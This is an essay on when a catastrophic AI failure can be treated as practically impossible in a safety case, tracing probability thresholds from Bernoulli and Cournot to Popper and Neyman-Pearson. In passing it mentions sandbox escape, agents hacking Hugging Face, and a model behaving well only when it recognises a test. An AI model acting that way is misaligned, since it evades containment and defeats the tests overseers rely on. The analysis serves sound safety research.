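# When may a catastrophic AI failure be treated as practically impossible? Probability thresholds in safety cases

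## What it means to rule out a failure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The older practice was to show that a plant was safe by following prescribed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

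Buhl and colleagues proposed the same method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described safety cases as something to build towards and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its own process by November.

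No safety case can cover every conceivable accident. An engineer assessing a bridge considers wind, corrosion and overloading but leaves out a direct hit by a meteorite, usually without mentioning it. It is harder to leave out AI failures without explanation, because the ones that matter most are catastrophic and nobody has yet seen an AI system cause one. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic failures as those causing harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The question is whether there is a probability below which a developer may treat such a failure as ruled out.

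### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case, which are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for instance that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. Evidence, such as test results or simulations, establishes the facts that the claim rests on. The argument, which is easy to forget, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case based on good test results must also explain why a model that gets those results would be safe outside the test.

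Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a company that wants to offer an AI model to anyone with a free online account. The case's top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case relies on an "inability argument": the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of the dangerous abilities on a list drawn up by experts. The evidence includes scores on tests of those abilities, a report by outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release. The case holds only until improvements exceed a stated buffer, after which the company must write a new one.

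Buhl and colleagues offer this sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound. The difficulty is that none of the evidence it lists measures an annual probability, and it does not explain how to get from test scores to one in ten million.

### Impossible, improbable, ignored

When people call a failure "ruled out", they may mean that it cannot happen, that its probability is below some number, or that they will act as if it will not happen. Each of these needs its own kind of support.

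"It cannot happen" is a statement about how the world works. Safety engineers first try to make it true by removing the hazard, which Feakins and colleagues call hazard elimination. For example, a plant that stores no chlorine cannot leak chlorine. For AI systems, such claims mostly rest on conditions that may themselves fail. A model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, cannot reach the internet as long as the seal holds. Its escape therefore has a probability that depends on the quality of the sandbox, even if it looks impossible. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

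A failure whose probability is correctly estimated to be below one in a million can still happen tomorrow. The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the general public from Britain's regulator of industrial risk, makes this point plainly: "Remote risk is not the same as no risk at all."

"We will act as if it will not happen" is a decision. The same guide uses lightning as an everyday example. According to the guide, the chance that lightning will kill a given person is about one in ten million a year, and the possibility does not affect how people behave, apart from a few simple precautions. People know that lightning kills, but they have decided, mostly without thinking about it, to plan their days as if it will not kill them.

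These statements are easily confused in safety arguments. The example claim in Lee and colleagues uses the word "cannot", but tests for a claim of that kind could at best support a small probability. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI and cyberattacks because its claim that the system "poses no risk" of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their complaint is about the proper form of a safety argument, but the missing argument is also where a reader would have learned whether "no risk" meant impossible, improbable or ignored.

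Deciding to ignore an event also requires a reason beyond the estimate of its probability. Whether an event with a probability of one in ten million can be ignored depends on its consequences and the resources needed to guard against it. One old proposal for getting from the estimate to the decision is Cournot's principle, that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen.

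### Two kinds of threshold

Safety rules use two kinds of threshold. A practical-impossibility threshold is a probability below which analysts treat a failure as if it will not happen. A tolerability threshold is a level of risk that people accept but still include in the analysis.

American law has a clear example of treating an event as practically impossible. The Department of Energy has to calculate how a proposed permanent store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would perform over at least 10,000 years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), those calculations "shall not include" events with an estimated chance of less than one in 100,000,000 per year. The department must leave these events out entirely rather than include them at a very low weight. A companion rule in the same code, *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in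 the performance assessments* (2013), sets the same threshold and requires the department to consider events above it.

The Yucca Mountain rule applies to an event's *estimated* chance, so an event that is actually far more likely is still excluded if its estimated chance falls below the threshold. For some of the required calculations, the threshold is much higher, at one in 100,000 per year. An event with a chance of one in a million per year is therefore included in some calculations and excluded from others, which shows that the threshold is a feature of the analysis rather than the event.

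By contrast, tolerating a risk in the Health and Safety Executive's sense means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. The Executive's guide states expressly that a tolerated risk is not negligible. Feakins and colleagues describe the same practice in safety engineering generally. Some risk always remains after every precaution, and a named person accepts it, but the engineers still document it. The figure of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a limit on tolerated risk, since it caps a risk that the company is supposed to have added up.

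An analyst who treats a failure as practically impossible leaves it out of later risk totals, whereas one who merely tolerates it still counts it. The difference matters when there are many small risks. Suppose a system can fail catastrophically in 200 separate ways, each with a probability of one in 200 million per year. If the threshold for practical impossibility is one in 100 million per year, the first analyst drops all 200 and reports a total of zero. The second adds them up and gets one in a million per year, a hundred times the threshold.

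People still use the more drastic kind of line because engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and an infinite severity would make any probability above zero outweigh everything else. Feakins and colleagues remark that the severity would appear to be infinite if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They think that the British principle of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem, but it seems unlikely to do so alone. The principle lets a company stop when the cost of a further precaution is grossly disproportionate to the gain, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite gain. Either the severity must be finite or the smallest probabilities must be removed before they are multiplied by it.

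### What kind of probability a catastrophe can have

Both kinds of threshold presuppose that the failure has a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes several accounts of what that could mean, and they differ for an event that nobody has observed.

The simplest account defines a probability as a frequency, the number of failures divided by the number of trials. This works well for hard disks, which fail often enough to count, but poorly for unprecedented events. If someone tosses a fair coin once, the frequency of heads is either zero or one. A catastrophe that has never occurred has a frequency of zero, so this account would make every new kind of disaster impossible until it happened. A record of 1,000 trials also cannot yield a frequency of one in a million, because the smallest frequency above zero is one in 1,000.

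Some frequentists instead define probability as the frequency that would emerge if the trials continued forever. Richard von Mises, who held such a view, therefore accepted that a single named person's probability of death "has no meaning at all for us". Someone still has to choose which series of trials to use. A new AI model can be grouped with all AI models, with models from the same company or with models trained by the same method, and the frequency of failure may differ between these groups.

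A second account treats probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared it to a habit. A die has a "would-be", a disposition to land in certain ways, whether or not anyone throws it. Karl Popper attributed the tendency to the whole set-up, including the thrower. Most people asking about an AI system probably want to know its propensity to fail in a given deployment, which may be real even if the system has not yet failed. If the set-up is repeatable, as when a single model answers the same kind of request many times, the tendency should appear as a long-run frequency, and tests can provide evidence about it. A one-off event, such as the first release of a new kind of system, gives no such frequency to observe. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable and so "metaphysical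 rather than scientific".

The third account takes probability to be a degree of belief, which one can think of as the odds at which a person would bet. A person can have a degree of belief about anything, including an unprecedented catastrophe. The most permissive version requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another and change properly with new evidence. This allows unreasonable beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could be practically certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. A developer who sincerely believes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion can meet this standard without giving a reviewer any reason to agree. Stricter versions require beliefs to follow known frequencies and physical chances where there are any. Some also require that nothing possible gets a probability of exactly zero, which means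 that favourable evidence can make a possible catastrophe less probable but can never rule it out entirely.

A catastrophe that has never been observed has no useful frequency. It may have a propensity, but nobody can measure that directly. The probability in a safety case is someone's degree of belief about that propensity, and its usefulness depends on how tightly observations, such as those of smaller failures and component behaviour, constrain it.

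### Why a threshold needs a unit

A probability threshold like "one in a billion" needs a unit, such as per use, per hour or per year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives examples from other industries. The American limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is one in a billion per flight-hour, while British nuclear limits apply per plant-year. Comparing such figures requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of uses, hours or years over which the failure could occur.

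The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that a single use ends in failure. The use then goes well with probability 1 − p. If n uses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on another, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n, which for small p is roughly 1 − exp(−np).

The product np is also the expected number of failures. For a system with a billion uses a year:

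| Probability of failure per use | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10 million billion | 0.0000001 | about 1 in 10 million |

The second row shows that a developer who ruled out every failure with a probability of one in a billion per use would be ruling out something that will more likely than not happen within the year. The last row gives the probability per use needed to meet Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year, if a single use could cause the catastrophe.

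Small risks add up across many people or many years. A one in ten million chance per year of being killed by lightning is negligible for one person, but in a country of 60 million people it comes to about six deaths a year. An event at the Yucca Mountain threshold of one in 100 million per year has a chance of about one in 10,000 over the 10,000 years that the calculations cover.

The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful for AI. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, and a user who finds a request that defeats its safeguards can repeat it and share it, so failures cluster. An average of one failure a year might mean a thousand failures in one year out of a thousand and none in the rest. The chance of at least one failure in a given year would then be 0.1%, instead of 63% if failures were independent, but the average would be the same and the bad year would be far worse.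 The probability of failure per use may also change, because people who want the system to fail will look for the requests most likely to make it fail.

A usable threshold has to specify the event, the exposure and the probability. Where to set the threshold for a catastrophic AI failure depends partly on what is at stake and who bears the risk. Showing that a system falls below it takes evidence, and at one failure in ten million billion uses, it is not obvious what that evidence would be.

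## 1713 to 1950: very small probability as practical impossibility

People decided which dangers to disregard long before anyone could calculate a probability. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century that "probable certainty" was sufficient. More than a century later, the theologian Jean Gerson wrote of a "moral" certainty that comes from likely conjectures instead of proof. "Moral" comes from the Latin *mos*, meaning custom, and a morally certain thing is certain enough to act on in ordinary life.

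### Bernoulli, Buffon and the first numbers

In *The Art of Conjecturing*, published posthumously in 1713, the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli called something morally certain when its probability falls short of full certainty by an imperceptible amount (quoted in Gurevich and Passmore, 2011, *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*). He argued that because people can rarely get full certainty, necessity and custom make them treat the morally certain as certain. He wanted magistrates to fix the limit for moral certainty, for example at 99/100 or 999/1000.

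Bernoulli did not choose between these numbers, but the difference matters in practice. If a court convicts 1,000 people on exactly the lower degree of certainty, about ten of them will be innocent, compared with about one on the higher. He evidently thought that somebody with public authority had to make this choice because it could not be derived mathematically.

Bernoulli also needed moral certainty for his own theorem. He proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably lie close to its probability (Shafer and Vovk 2003, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the foundations of probability). Cournot's *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, English translation 2013) gives a worked example. An urn holds two white balls and one black one, and someone draws a ball 9,000 times, putting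 it back each time. The probability is 19,999/20,000 that the number of white draws will lie between 5,819 and 6,181. After nine million draws, the same probability applies to a much narrower range, from 66.60% to 66.73% white. More draws narrow the range or shrink the probability of falling outside it, but that probability never reaches zero. Anyone who says that white balls *will* make up about two thirds of the draws has to treat it as zero.

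The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed his own threshold for moral certainty in a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He looked for a risk that sensible people ignore and used mortality tables to estimate its probability. A man of 56 has roughly one chance in 10,000 of dying within the next 24 hours, but he gives the possibility no thought if he feels well. Buffon concluded that people should disregard a probability this small when deciding how to act, and that a probability of 9,999/10,000 therefore amounts to moral certainty. He thought the sunrise was more certain, but only in degree.

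Buffon's method is attractive because it starts from what people do, but his number depends heavily on his choice of a day as the unit. A risk of one in 10,000 a day adds up to about 3.6% over a year, and a man of 56 with a family might well take that into account. The tables also count the sick together with the healthy, so a man who feels well faces a smaller risk than they show. He may also ignore the risk simply because he can do nothing about it today.

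Condorcet used the same approach but estimated the fraction differently and got a very different result, according to an old actuarial manual, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*. The manual dismisses the fraction as arbitrary, but allows that it may be useful for each man to work out which risks his own temperament lets him disregard. That advice is reasonable for someone who bears the risk himself, but it doesn't help when one party imposes a risk on another, as in Bernoulli's courts or the release of an AI model, because the two may have different temperaments.

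### Why the event has to be named in advance

In the 1760s the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert questioned whether a very long run of one outcome is possible. He thought that a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row was metaphysically possible but physically impossible, and that it had never happened and never would. The probability of such a run is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30.

But every other sequence of a hundred heads and tails has exactly the same probability, and one of these sequences occurs whenever someone tosses a coin a hundred times. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), a work on the foundations of physics, makes the general point that a rule forbidding every event below some fixed probability can exclude every possible history, and so any reality. A small probability is therefore not enough to make an event practically impossible.

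Gurevich and Passmore spell out the conditions that the usual short statement leaves implicit. Someone must specify the event before the trial, and there must be only one event and one trial. Given enough improbable events, at least one is likely to happen, and even a single improbable event is likely to happen if the trial is repeated often enough.

They then relax the timing condition, so that an event may also count if its description is simple enough that someone could naturally have written it down beforehand. One of their examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who for decades drew lots for the top line on the ballot. The Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. If both parties had an even chance in every draw, the probability of the Democrats getting it at least 40 times was about one in 52 billion. Nobody had predicted this result, but most people will conclude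 that the draws were not fair. The New Jersey Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure but did not order them, and Caputo was not punished.

This means that analysts writing a safety case cannot rule out a failure they have not described, however improbable it would have seemed.

### The cone on its tip

The French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot called an event physically impossible if its probability is infinitely small, even though it remains mathematically possible. His examples included a heavy cone balancing on its tip and a ball struck so exactly through its centre that it does not spin. Geometry allows both, but nobody expects to see either. Each is a single exact outcome among infinitely many others, and the causes at work have no connection with the geometry it requires. Cournot compared such an event to drawing the white ball when reaching blindly into an urn that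 holds one white ball and infinitely many black ones.

In 1843, Cournot gave this idea a use. He remarked that up to that point in his book he had been doing pure arithmetic, counting combinations and comparing the totals. One can calculate that a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads without learning anything about what coins do. Bernoulli's theorem alone does not connect the calculation to what coins do, because its conclusion is another probability.

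Cournot used vanishing probabilities to connect probability theory to the world. As the number of trials grows without limit, the probability that the observed frequency differs from the calculated probability by any given amount becomes infinitely small. Cournot considered such a difference physically impossible, like a cone balanced on its tip, so the calculated probability describes how often something actually happens. Shafer and Vovk think that Cournot was probably the first to say that probability theory gains empirical meaning *only* by declaring events of vanishing probability impossible. Paul Lévy defended the same view in 1925. He argued that an event's objective probability is a physical constant, like length or weight, and that people measure it by observing frequencies.

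The argument strictly covers only infinitely small probabilities, and nobody performs infinitely many trials. Shafer quotes a remark that an "infinitely small" probability can only be an exceedingly small one, since the tip of even a very sharp needle is not a mathematical point. The remark is sensible, but it again raises Bernoulli's question of how small is small enough. Cournot set no limit, but he ended his table of probabilities once the chance of a larger deviation had fallen to 0.000022, because he saw little use in continuing.

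In some parts of physics the exact threshold hardly matters. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann explained that processes such as the spreading of heat do not reverse because the states they would have to return to are extremely improbable. The chance that all the molecules in a litre of air are in the left half of their container at a given moment is 1 in 2^N, where N is about 2.5 × 10^22. Written as a decimal, this probability has more than 10^21 zeros before the first nonzero digit, so any plausible threshold would exclude it. The probabilities in safety cases, such as one in ten million, are much larger, so whether a failure counts as practically impossible depends on the threshold chosen.

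Cournot also restricted the kind of probability that could justify treating an event as practically impossible. Someone who knows nothing about a pair of dice can fairly bet as if a double six had a probability of 1/36, but if the dice are loaded, it may come up far more often. Cournot warned that such judgements, which vary with what each person knows, can mislead when people apply them to natural phenomena and social facts. A developer's low degree of belief in a catastrophe may reflect good evidence about the system or ignorance of how it fails. Cournot's reasoning supports ruling out the catastrophe only if the belief reflects good evidence.

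### This trial or many trials

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet gave the principle its present name, "Cournot's principle", in 1949. The Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov had called it Cournot's lemma, but Fréchet wanted to keep "lemma" for purely mathematical results. Fréchet also distinguished a strong form of the principle from a weak one (Shafer, 2006, *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*).

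Under the strong form, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a given trial. Under the weak form, it will happen very rarely over many trials. Borel, Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms became the standard foundation of probability theory, accepted the strong form, while Chuprov and Fréchet preferred the weak one.

The weak form is easier to believe, but less follows from it. Combined with Bernoulli's theorem, it implies that frequencies *usually* come close to probabilities. To estimate a probability from a single series of trials, one must also assume that what usually happens has happened this time, and Shafer points out that this step needs the strong form.

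A company about to release an AI model is in the same position. Suppose its analysts put the probability of a catastrophe during the whole deployment at one in ten million. The weak form implies only that catastrophes would be very rare in a long series of comparable deployments. The company has a single deployment, which could be one of the rare catastrophic ones. To conclude that *this* deployment will not end in catastrophe, the company has to rely on the strong form.

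The weak form is enough for a fire insurer, because the premiums from houses that don't burn pay for those that do. It may also be enough for a regulator who approves thousands of similar devices and wants to keep total failures low. But a long run of uneventful deployments cannot make up for one that kills tens of thousands of people, and a company may never have such a run.

Kolmogorov allowed the step from the usual case to a particular one only if there is some reason to assume that the particular case is a regular one, "that it has no special features". An aircraft from an established production line may meet this condition, but the first release of an AI model with new abilities probably does not, because those abilities are a special feature.

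The single trial also has to be the whole deployment, because a failure with negligible probability in one use may be likely over a year of use.

### Borel's scale

By the start of the twentieth century, many statisticians accepted that they had to decide what level of probability counts as practical certainty before they could apply probability theory. Émile Borel, who helped revive the subject in France, tried harder than most to say what the level should be. He called Cournot's principle "the only law of chance", but in a 1943 book for non-scientists, which Gurevich and Passmore quote, he admitted that this law was imprecise. His example was a typist who knows no German and reproduces the complete works of Goethe by typing at random. Everyone agrees that this will not happen. On a keyboard of thirty keys, the first 34 characters alone have a probability below 10^-50. Many cases fall between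 this one and merely surprising events, and Borel thought that the probability that counts as negligible depended on the circumstances.

His best-known answer, from 1939, is that a probability of 10^-6 is negligible on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale.

The names suggest that the limit should shrink as the number of people and occasions grows. The step from the human to the terrestrial scale fits this idea well if each person runs the risk only once. The world had roughly two billion inhabitants in 1939. If each of them ran a risk of 10^-15 once, the chance of it striking anyone would be about two in a million, close to the level that Borel considered negligible for one person. If they all ran it every day, the chance of at least one occurrence would be about 0.07% in a year and 3.6% in fifty years.

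The cosmic figure is harder to test because the result depends on what counts as an occasion. If each of 10^22 stars had ten billion inhabitants who ran the risk once, there would be 10^32 occasions, and the chance of even one occurrence would be one in a billion billion. The result is very different if every collision between molecules counts as an occasion. The Earth's atmosphere contains about 10^44 molecules, most of which collide with others billions of times a second, so an event with a probability of 10^-50 per collision would happen there more than a thousand times a second. Borel presumably meant events that somebody could notice.

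Exposure therefore explains only part of the scale. Counting people can explain why the terrestrial limit should be about a billion times lower than the human one, but not why one in a million is negligible for a single person. That threshold is a judgement about how people should behave, like Buffon's, and is a hundred times stricter than his.

The useful part of Borel's scale is that it divides the probability threshold by the amount of exposure. If a model is used a billion times a year and the uses are independent, holding the yearly chance of failure to 10^-6 requires a failure probability of about 10^-15 per use.

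*Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) proves that, under a restated version of the principle, at most one assignment of probabilities can fit a given experiment, even though the notions involved remain vague. This can be enough for someone who wants to know what probability means, but someone who has to approve or refuse a particular system still needs an exact numerical limit.

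### "It can still happen"

The principle had little success in Germany. In 1886, the philosopher Johannes von Kries accepted Bernoulli's theorem as mathematics but denied that it shows what will happen. In his view, it shows only that a large gap between frequency and probability is just as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes. In his influential 1903 textbook, Emanuel Czuber named Bernoulli, d'Alembert and Buffon among those who had gone wrong, and objected that an event can still happen however small its probability is. The English logician John Venn likewise thought it a common mistake to suppose that very unlikely things never happen.

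Taken literally, the objection is correct. Shafer and Vovk reply that the disagreement can look like a quibble about words. Cournot says that the event will not happen, von Kries says that it is as unlikely as other events that nobody expects, and both then proceed as if it will not happen. Shafer and Vovk add that Cournot chose his wording because he wanted a definite prediction that would connect the mathematics with the world.

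The reply works for a single event that nobody can do much about, but it is weaker where precautions are cheap. A householder who believes a fire is very unlikely may still buy an extinguisher, while one who believes there will be no fire has no reason to. Von Kries and Cournot could act alike over one coin toss and still write different safety cases, because only von Kries would count the small risks in the total.

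The French state lottery, which ran from 1758 to 1834, offers an example of how officials dealt with a very small probability. At each draw, the lottery picked five of the numbers from 1 to 90, which allows 43,949,268 combinations if the order does not matter. Shafer's slides cite Stephen Stigler's history of the lottery for the claim that the French government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. The prizes listed in Stigler, *French Lottery Data*, make the claim look a little too strong, since the lottery did offer a prize for this. Combining those prizes with the odds given by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) shows what each bet was worth:

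| Numbers guessed | Chance of winning | Prize, as a multiple of the stake | Average return on a stake of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 18 | 15 | 83 |
| 2 | 1 in 400.5 | 270 | 67 |
| 3 | 1 in 11,748 | 5,500 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 in 511,038 | 75,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 in 43,949,268 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

Bettors got worse terms on less likely wins, and on a five-number bet the state kept almost 98% of the money on average. Officials advertised the prize, so they cannot have thought that a win was strictly impossible. If they neglected the possibility, they did so in their finances, by treating the stakes on five numbers as income and setting nothing aside.

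Whether that was safe depended on how many people placed the bet. With one five-number ticket in each of the 6,606 draws in Stigler's data, the chance of at least one winner would have been about one in 6,700. With 1,000 different tickets in each draw, it would have been about 14%, and with 10,000, about 78%. The odds on a single ticket are the same in each case, so officials could not have used those odds alone to judge whether to expect a winner. If someone had won, the state would have owed a million times the stake, but it could still have held the next draw.

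## 1934 to 2026: Popper's rule, Neyman's objections and the replies

Karl Popper came to the problem of small probabilities from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All ravens are black" qualifies because a single white raven would refute it.

Probability statements do not seem to qualify. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, most people will stop believing that it is fair. But a fair coin will do this with probability 1 in 2^1000, so the run does not strictly contradict the belief. Popper added that anyone who thinks the coin is fair must expect such a run if the tossing goes on long enough. Even if such runs come far too often, a stubborn defender can treat the whole record as one longer and rarer run.

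Popper conceded that this seemed fatal to his account of science. Physics is full of probability statements, and physicists readily discard one that keeps failing. He thought they could do so only because they had decided to treat highly improbable events as ruled out. He then asked the question Bernoulli had left to the magistrates: "Where are we to draw the line?"

### What Popper's rule prohibits

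Popper argued that without a rule, scientists could attribute any regularity to coincidence, which would explain nothing. For example, particles moving entirely at random would, very occasionally, all move for a while as the law of gravity requires. Someone could therefore "explain" gravity by assuming that the universe has lasted long enough for such a period to be likely and that we are living in one. Popper later complained that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had used this kind of argument in earnest, to claim that a universe that has run down will almost certainly wind itself up again given enough time.

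Popper's rule, in section 68 of the book, is never to explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. If a theory makes an effect extremely improbable, scientists treat the theory as prohibiting it, and they reject the theory if they can produce the effect repeatedly. Popper presented this as a decision about method, so he did not have to claim that improbable things never occur.

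The remaining question is how small a probability must be before it can be neglected. Popper imagined asking a physicist whether he would neglect a probability of 0.001 or one of 0.000001, and expected him not to care. In work like Boltzmann's on gases, there are so many molecules that the choice hardly changes the predictions. The following table shows the effect of large numbers for a fair coin. It gives how far the share of heads must be from 50% before the deviation is improbable enough to neglect.

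| Probability neglected | 10,000 tosses | 10^22 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 1.6 billionths of a point |
| 1 in a million | 2.4 percentage points | 2.4 billionths of a point |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.6 percentage points | 3.6 billionths of a point |

With 10^22 tosses, roughly the number of molecules in half a litre of air, no instrument could tell the three rows apart, so the precision of the measurement sets the threshold and nobody has to choose a probability. With 10,000 tosses, the choice matters: a result of 52% heads refutes the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the threshold is one in 1,000, but not if it is one in a million.

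Safety cases cannot avoid the choice in this way, because a catastrophe is a single event and offers no average over many events.

Popper's rule also covers less than it seems to. It tells scientists when to give up a theory, but it does not entitle anyone to predict that an improbable event will not happen. He did not deny that the molecules in a small volume of gas might for a moment all withdraw into one part of it. He argued that a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could never tell whether he had seen it or made a mistake. When the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that some things never happen because they are too improbable, Popper said that he would rather make no claim about whether such things happen.

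Under this rule, a catastrophe that happened once, through circumstances nobody could recreate, would not refute a claim that such failures are extremely rare, although a request that defeated an AI model's safeguards every time somebody tried it would, because that effect is reproducible. The rule makes sense in a laboratory, where a result that nobody can repeat is probably an error, but a catastrophe does harm even if nobody can repeat it.

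### Neyman's paradox

Statisticians were already using similar tests. In a significance test of the kind Ronald Fisher promoted, a researcher states a hypothesis, works out which results would be very improbable if it were true, and rejects it if one of those results occurs. The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that a small probability alone cannot justify the rejection, because every hypothesis makes many different results improbable.

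A standard example is an instrument whose readings, if it works properly, follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reading above 1.96 or below −1.96 has a probability of about 5%, and in most textbooks it would count as evidence that something is wrong. But a reading between −0.063 and 0.063 also has a probability of about 5%. If an event with a probability of 5% is reason enough to reject the hypothesis that the instrument works properly, a reading of 0.01 justifies rejecting it as much as a reading of 2.5 does.

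Almost everyone feels that a reading of 2.5 is suspicious and that one of 0.01 is not. Neyman and his collaborator Egon Pearson explained this by the alternatives people have in mind. The table shows how often a reading would fall in each region if the instrument worked, if its readings had shifted up or down by 3, and if it had got stuck near 0 (with a standard deviation of 0.02).

| Region | Working | Shifted up by 3 | Shifted down by 3 | Stuck near 0 |
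|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 5% | 85% | 85% | practically 0 |
| Between −0.063 and 0.063 | 5% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 99.8% |
| Above 1.645 | 5% | 91% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

All three regions are equally improbable for a working instrument. Someone who fears a shift should reject the hypothesis when the reading is far from 0, while someone who fears a stuck instrument should reject it when the reading is very close to 0. Watching only the upper end, as in the last row, is the better test for an upward shift but useless for a downward one. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) notes that typically no region is best against every alternative, so a tester has to favour some alternatives over others.

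Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, traces the demand for alternative hypotheses back to Pearson, who later called it the "original heresy". He thought that with only one hypothesis, there were too many ways to specify the test and the choice among them was arbitrary.

AI testing has a counterpart to the stuck instrument. Many failures in a test count against a model if the alternative is that it fails now and then, but hardly any failures would be suspicious if the alternative is that it behaves carefully only when it recognises a test. A very good test result is therefore not very informative until the developer also says which kinds of bad model would have produced a different one.

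### Two ways to be wrong

When a hypothesis is tested against alternatives, the tester can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error is accepting one that is false. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, the tester fixes the probability of a Type I error in advance, often at 5% or 1%, and then looks for the test with the smallest probability of a Type II error.

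Suppose a developer considers a model acceptable if it mishandles one request in 10,000 and unacceptable if it mishandles one in 1,000. Testers send it 3,000 requests and must decide how many failures are enough to reject it.

| Reject the model after | Chance of rejecting the acceptable model | Chance of accepting the unacceptable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 26% | 5% |
| 2 failures | 4% | 20% |
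| 3 failures | 0.4% | 42% |

A tester who follows the custom of keeping Type I errors below 5% will choose the second row, and will let the unacceptable model through one time in five. The custom protects the developer from an unfair rejection. If releasing a bad model would be far worse than delaying a good one, the first row is the better choice, even though its test wrongly rejects the acceptable model about a quarter of the time. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the probabilities in the table don't measure.

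Neyman concluded from cases like this that accepting a hypothesis means only choosing one action over another, and does not require believing the hypothesis. Mayo quotes him as saying that a statistical test is for occasions "when circumstances force us to make a choice between two courses of action". His model case was a factory deciding whether to ship a batch that may contain defective goods. The level there is whatever rate of mistakes the business can afford.

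In Neyman's theory the user of the test chooses the significance level, so critics of a fixed level were sometimes attacking a view that the theory did not require. Neyman (1977) quotes one critic who called it untenable to hold the level at a set value such as 1% or 5%, and complains that this critic had occasionally misrepresented him.

This fits the release of an AI model fairly well, since a safety case ends in a choice between two actions. Neyman's justification for his tests fits less well, because it guarantees only that someone who keeps using them will not be wrong too often. A test with a 5% rate of false rejections does not give a 5% probability that a particular rejection is false. Mayo reports that Pearson himself did not accept low long-run error rates as the reason for using the tests in science, where he saw them as "a means of learning". For a developer deciding on a single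 dangerous release, a long-run guarantee has the same limits as the weak form of Cournot's principle.

### Gillies, Redhead and the choice of region

Donald Gillies tried to make Popper's approach work without alternative hypotheses. In a 1971 paper and a 1973 book, he proposed a "falsifying rule" that lets scientists neglect small probabilities in certain circumstances. Like Fisher, he picked out for each hypothesis a standard set of results that would be very improbable if it were true, and counted any of them as falsifying it. Popper was pleased, and in 1972 he added a note to his own book referring readers to Gillies for a new solution.

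Gillies knew that his rule and the theory of Neyman and Pearson sometimes lead to opposite conclusions, and he argued that statisticians should give up the theory. According to *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, falsificationists like Gillies object that testing a hypothesis against alternatives forces the tester to restrict the alternatives artificially.

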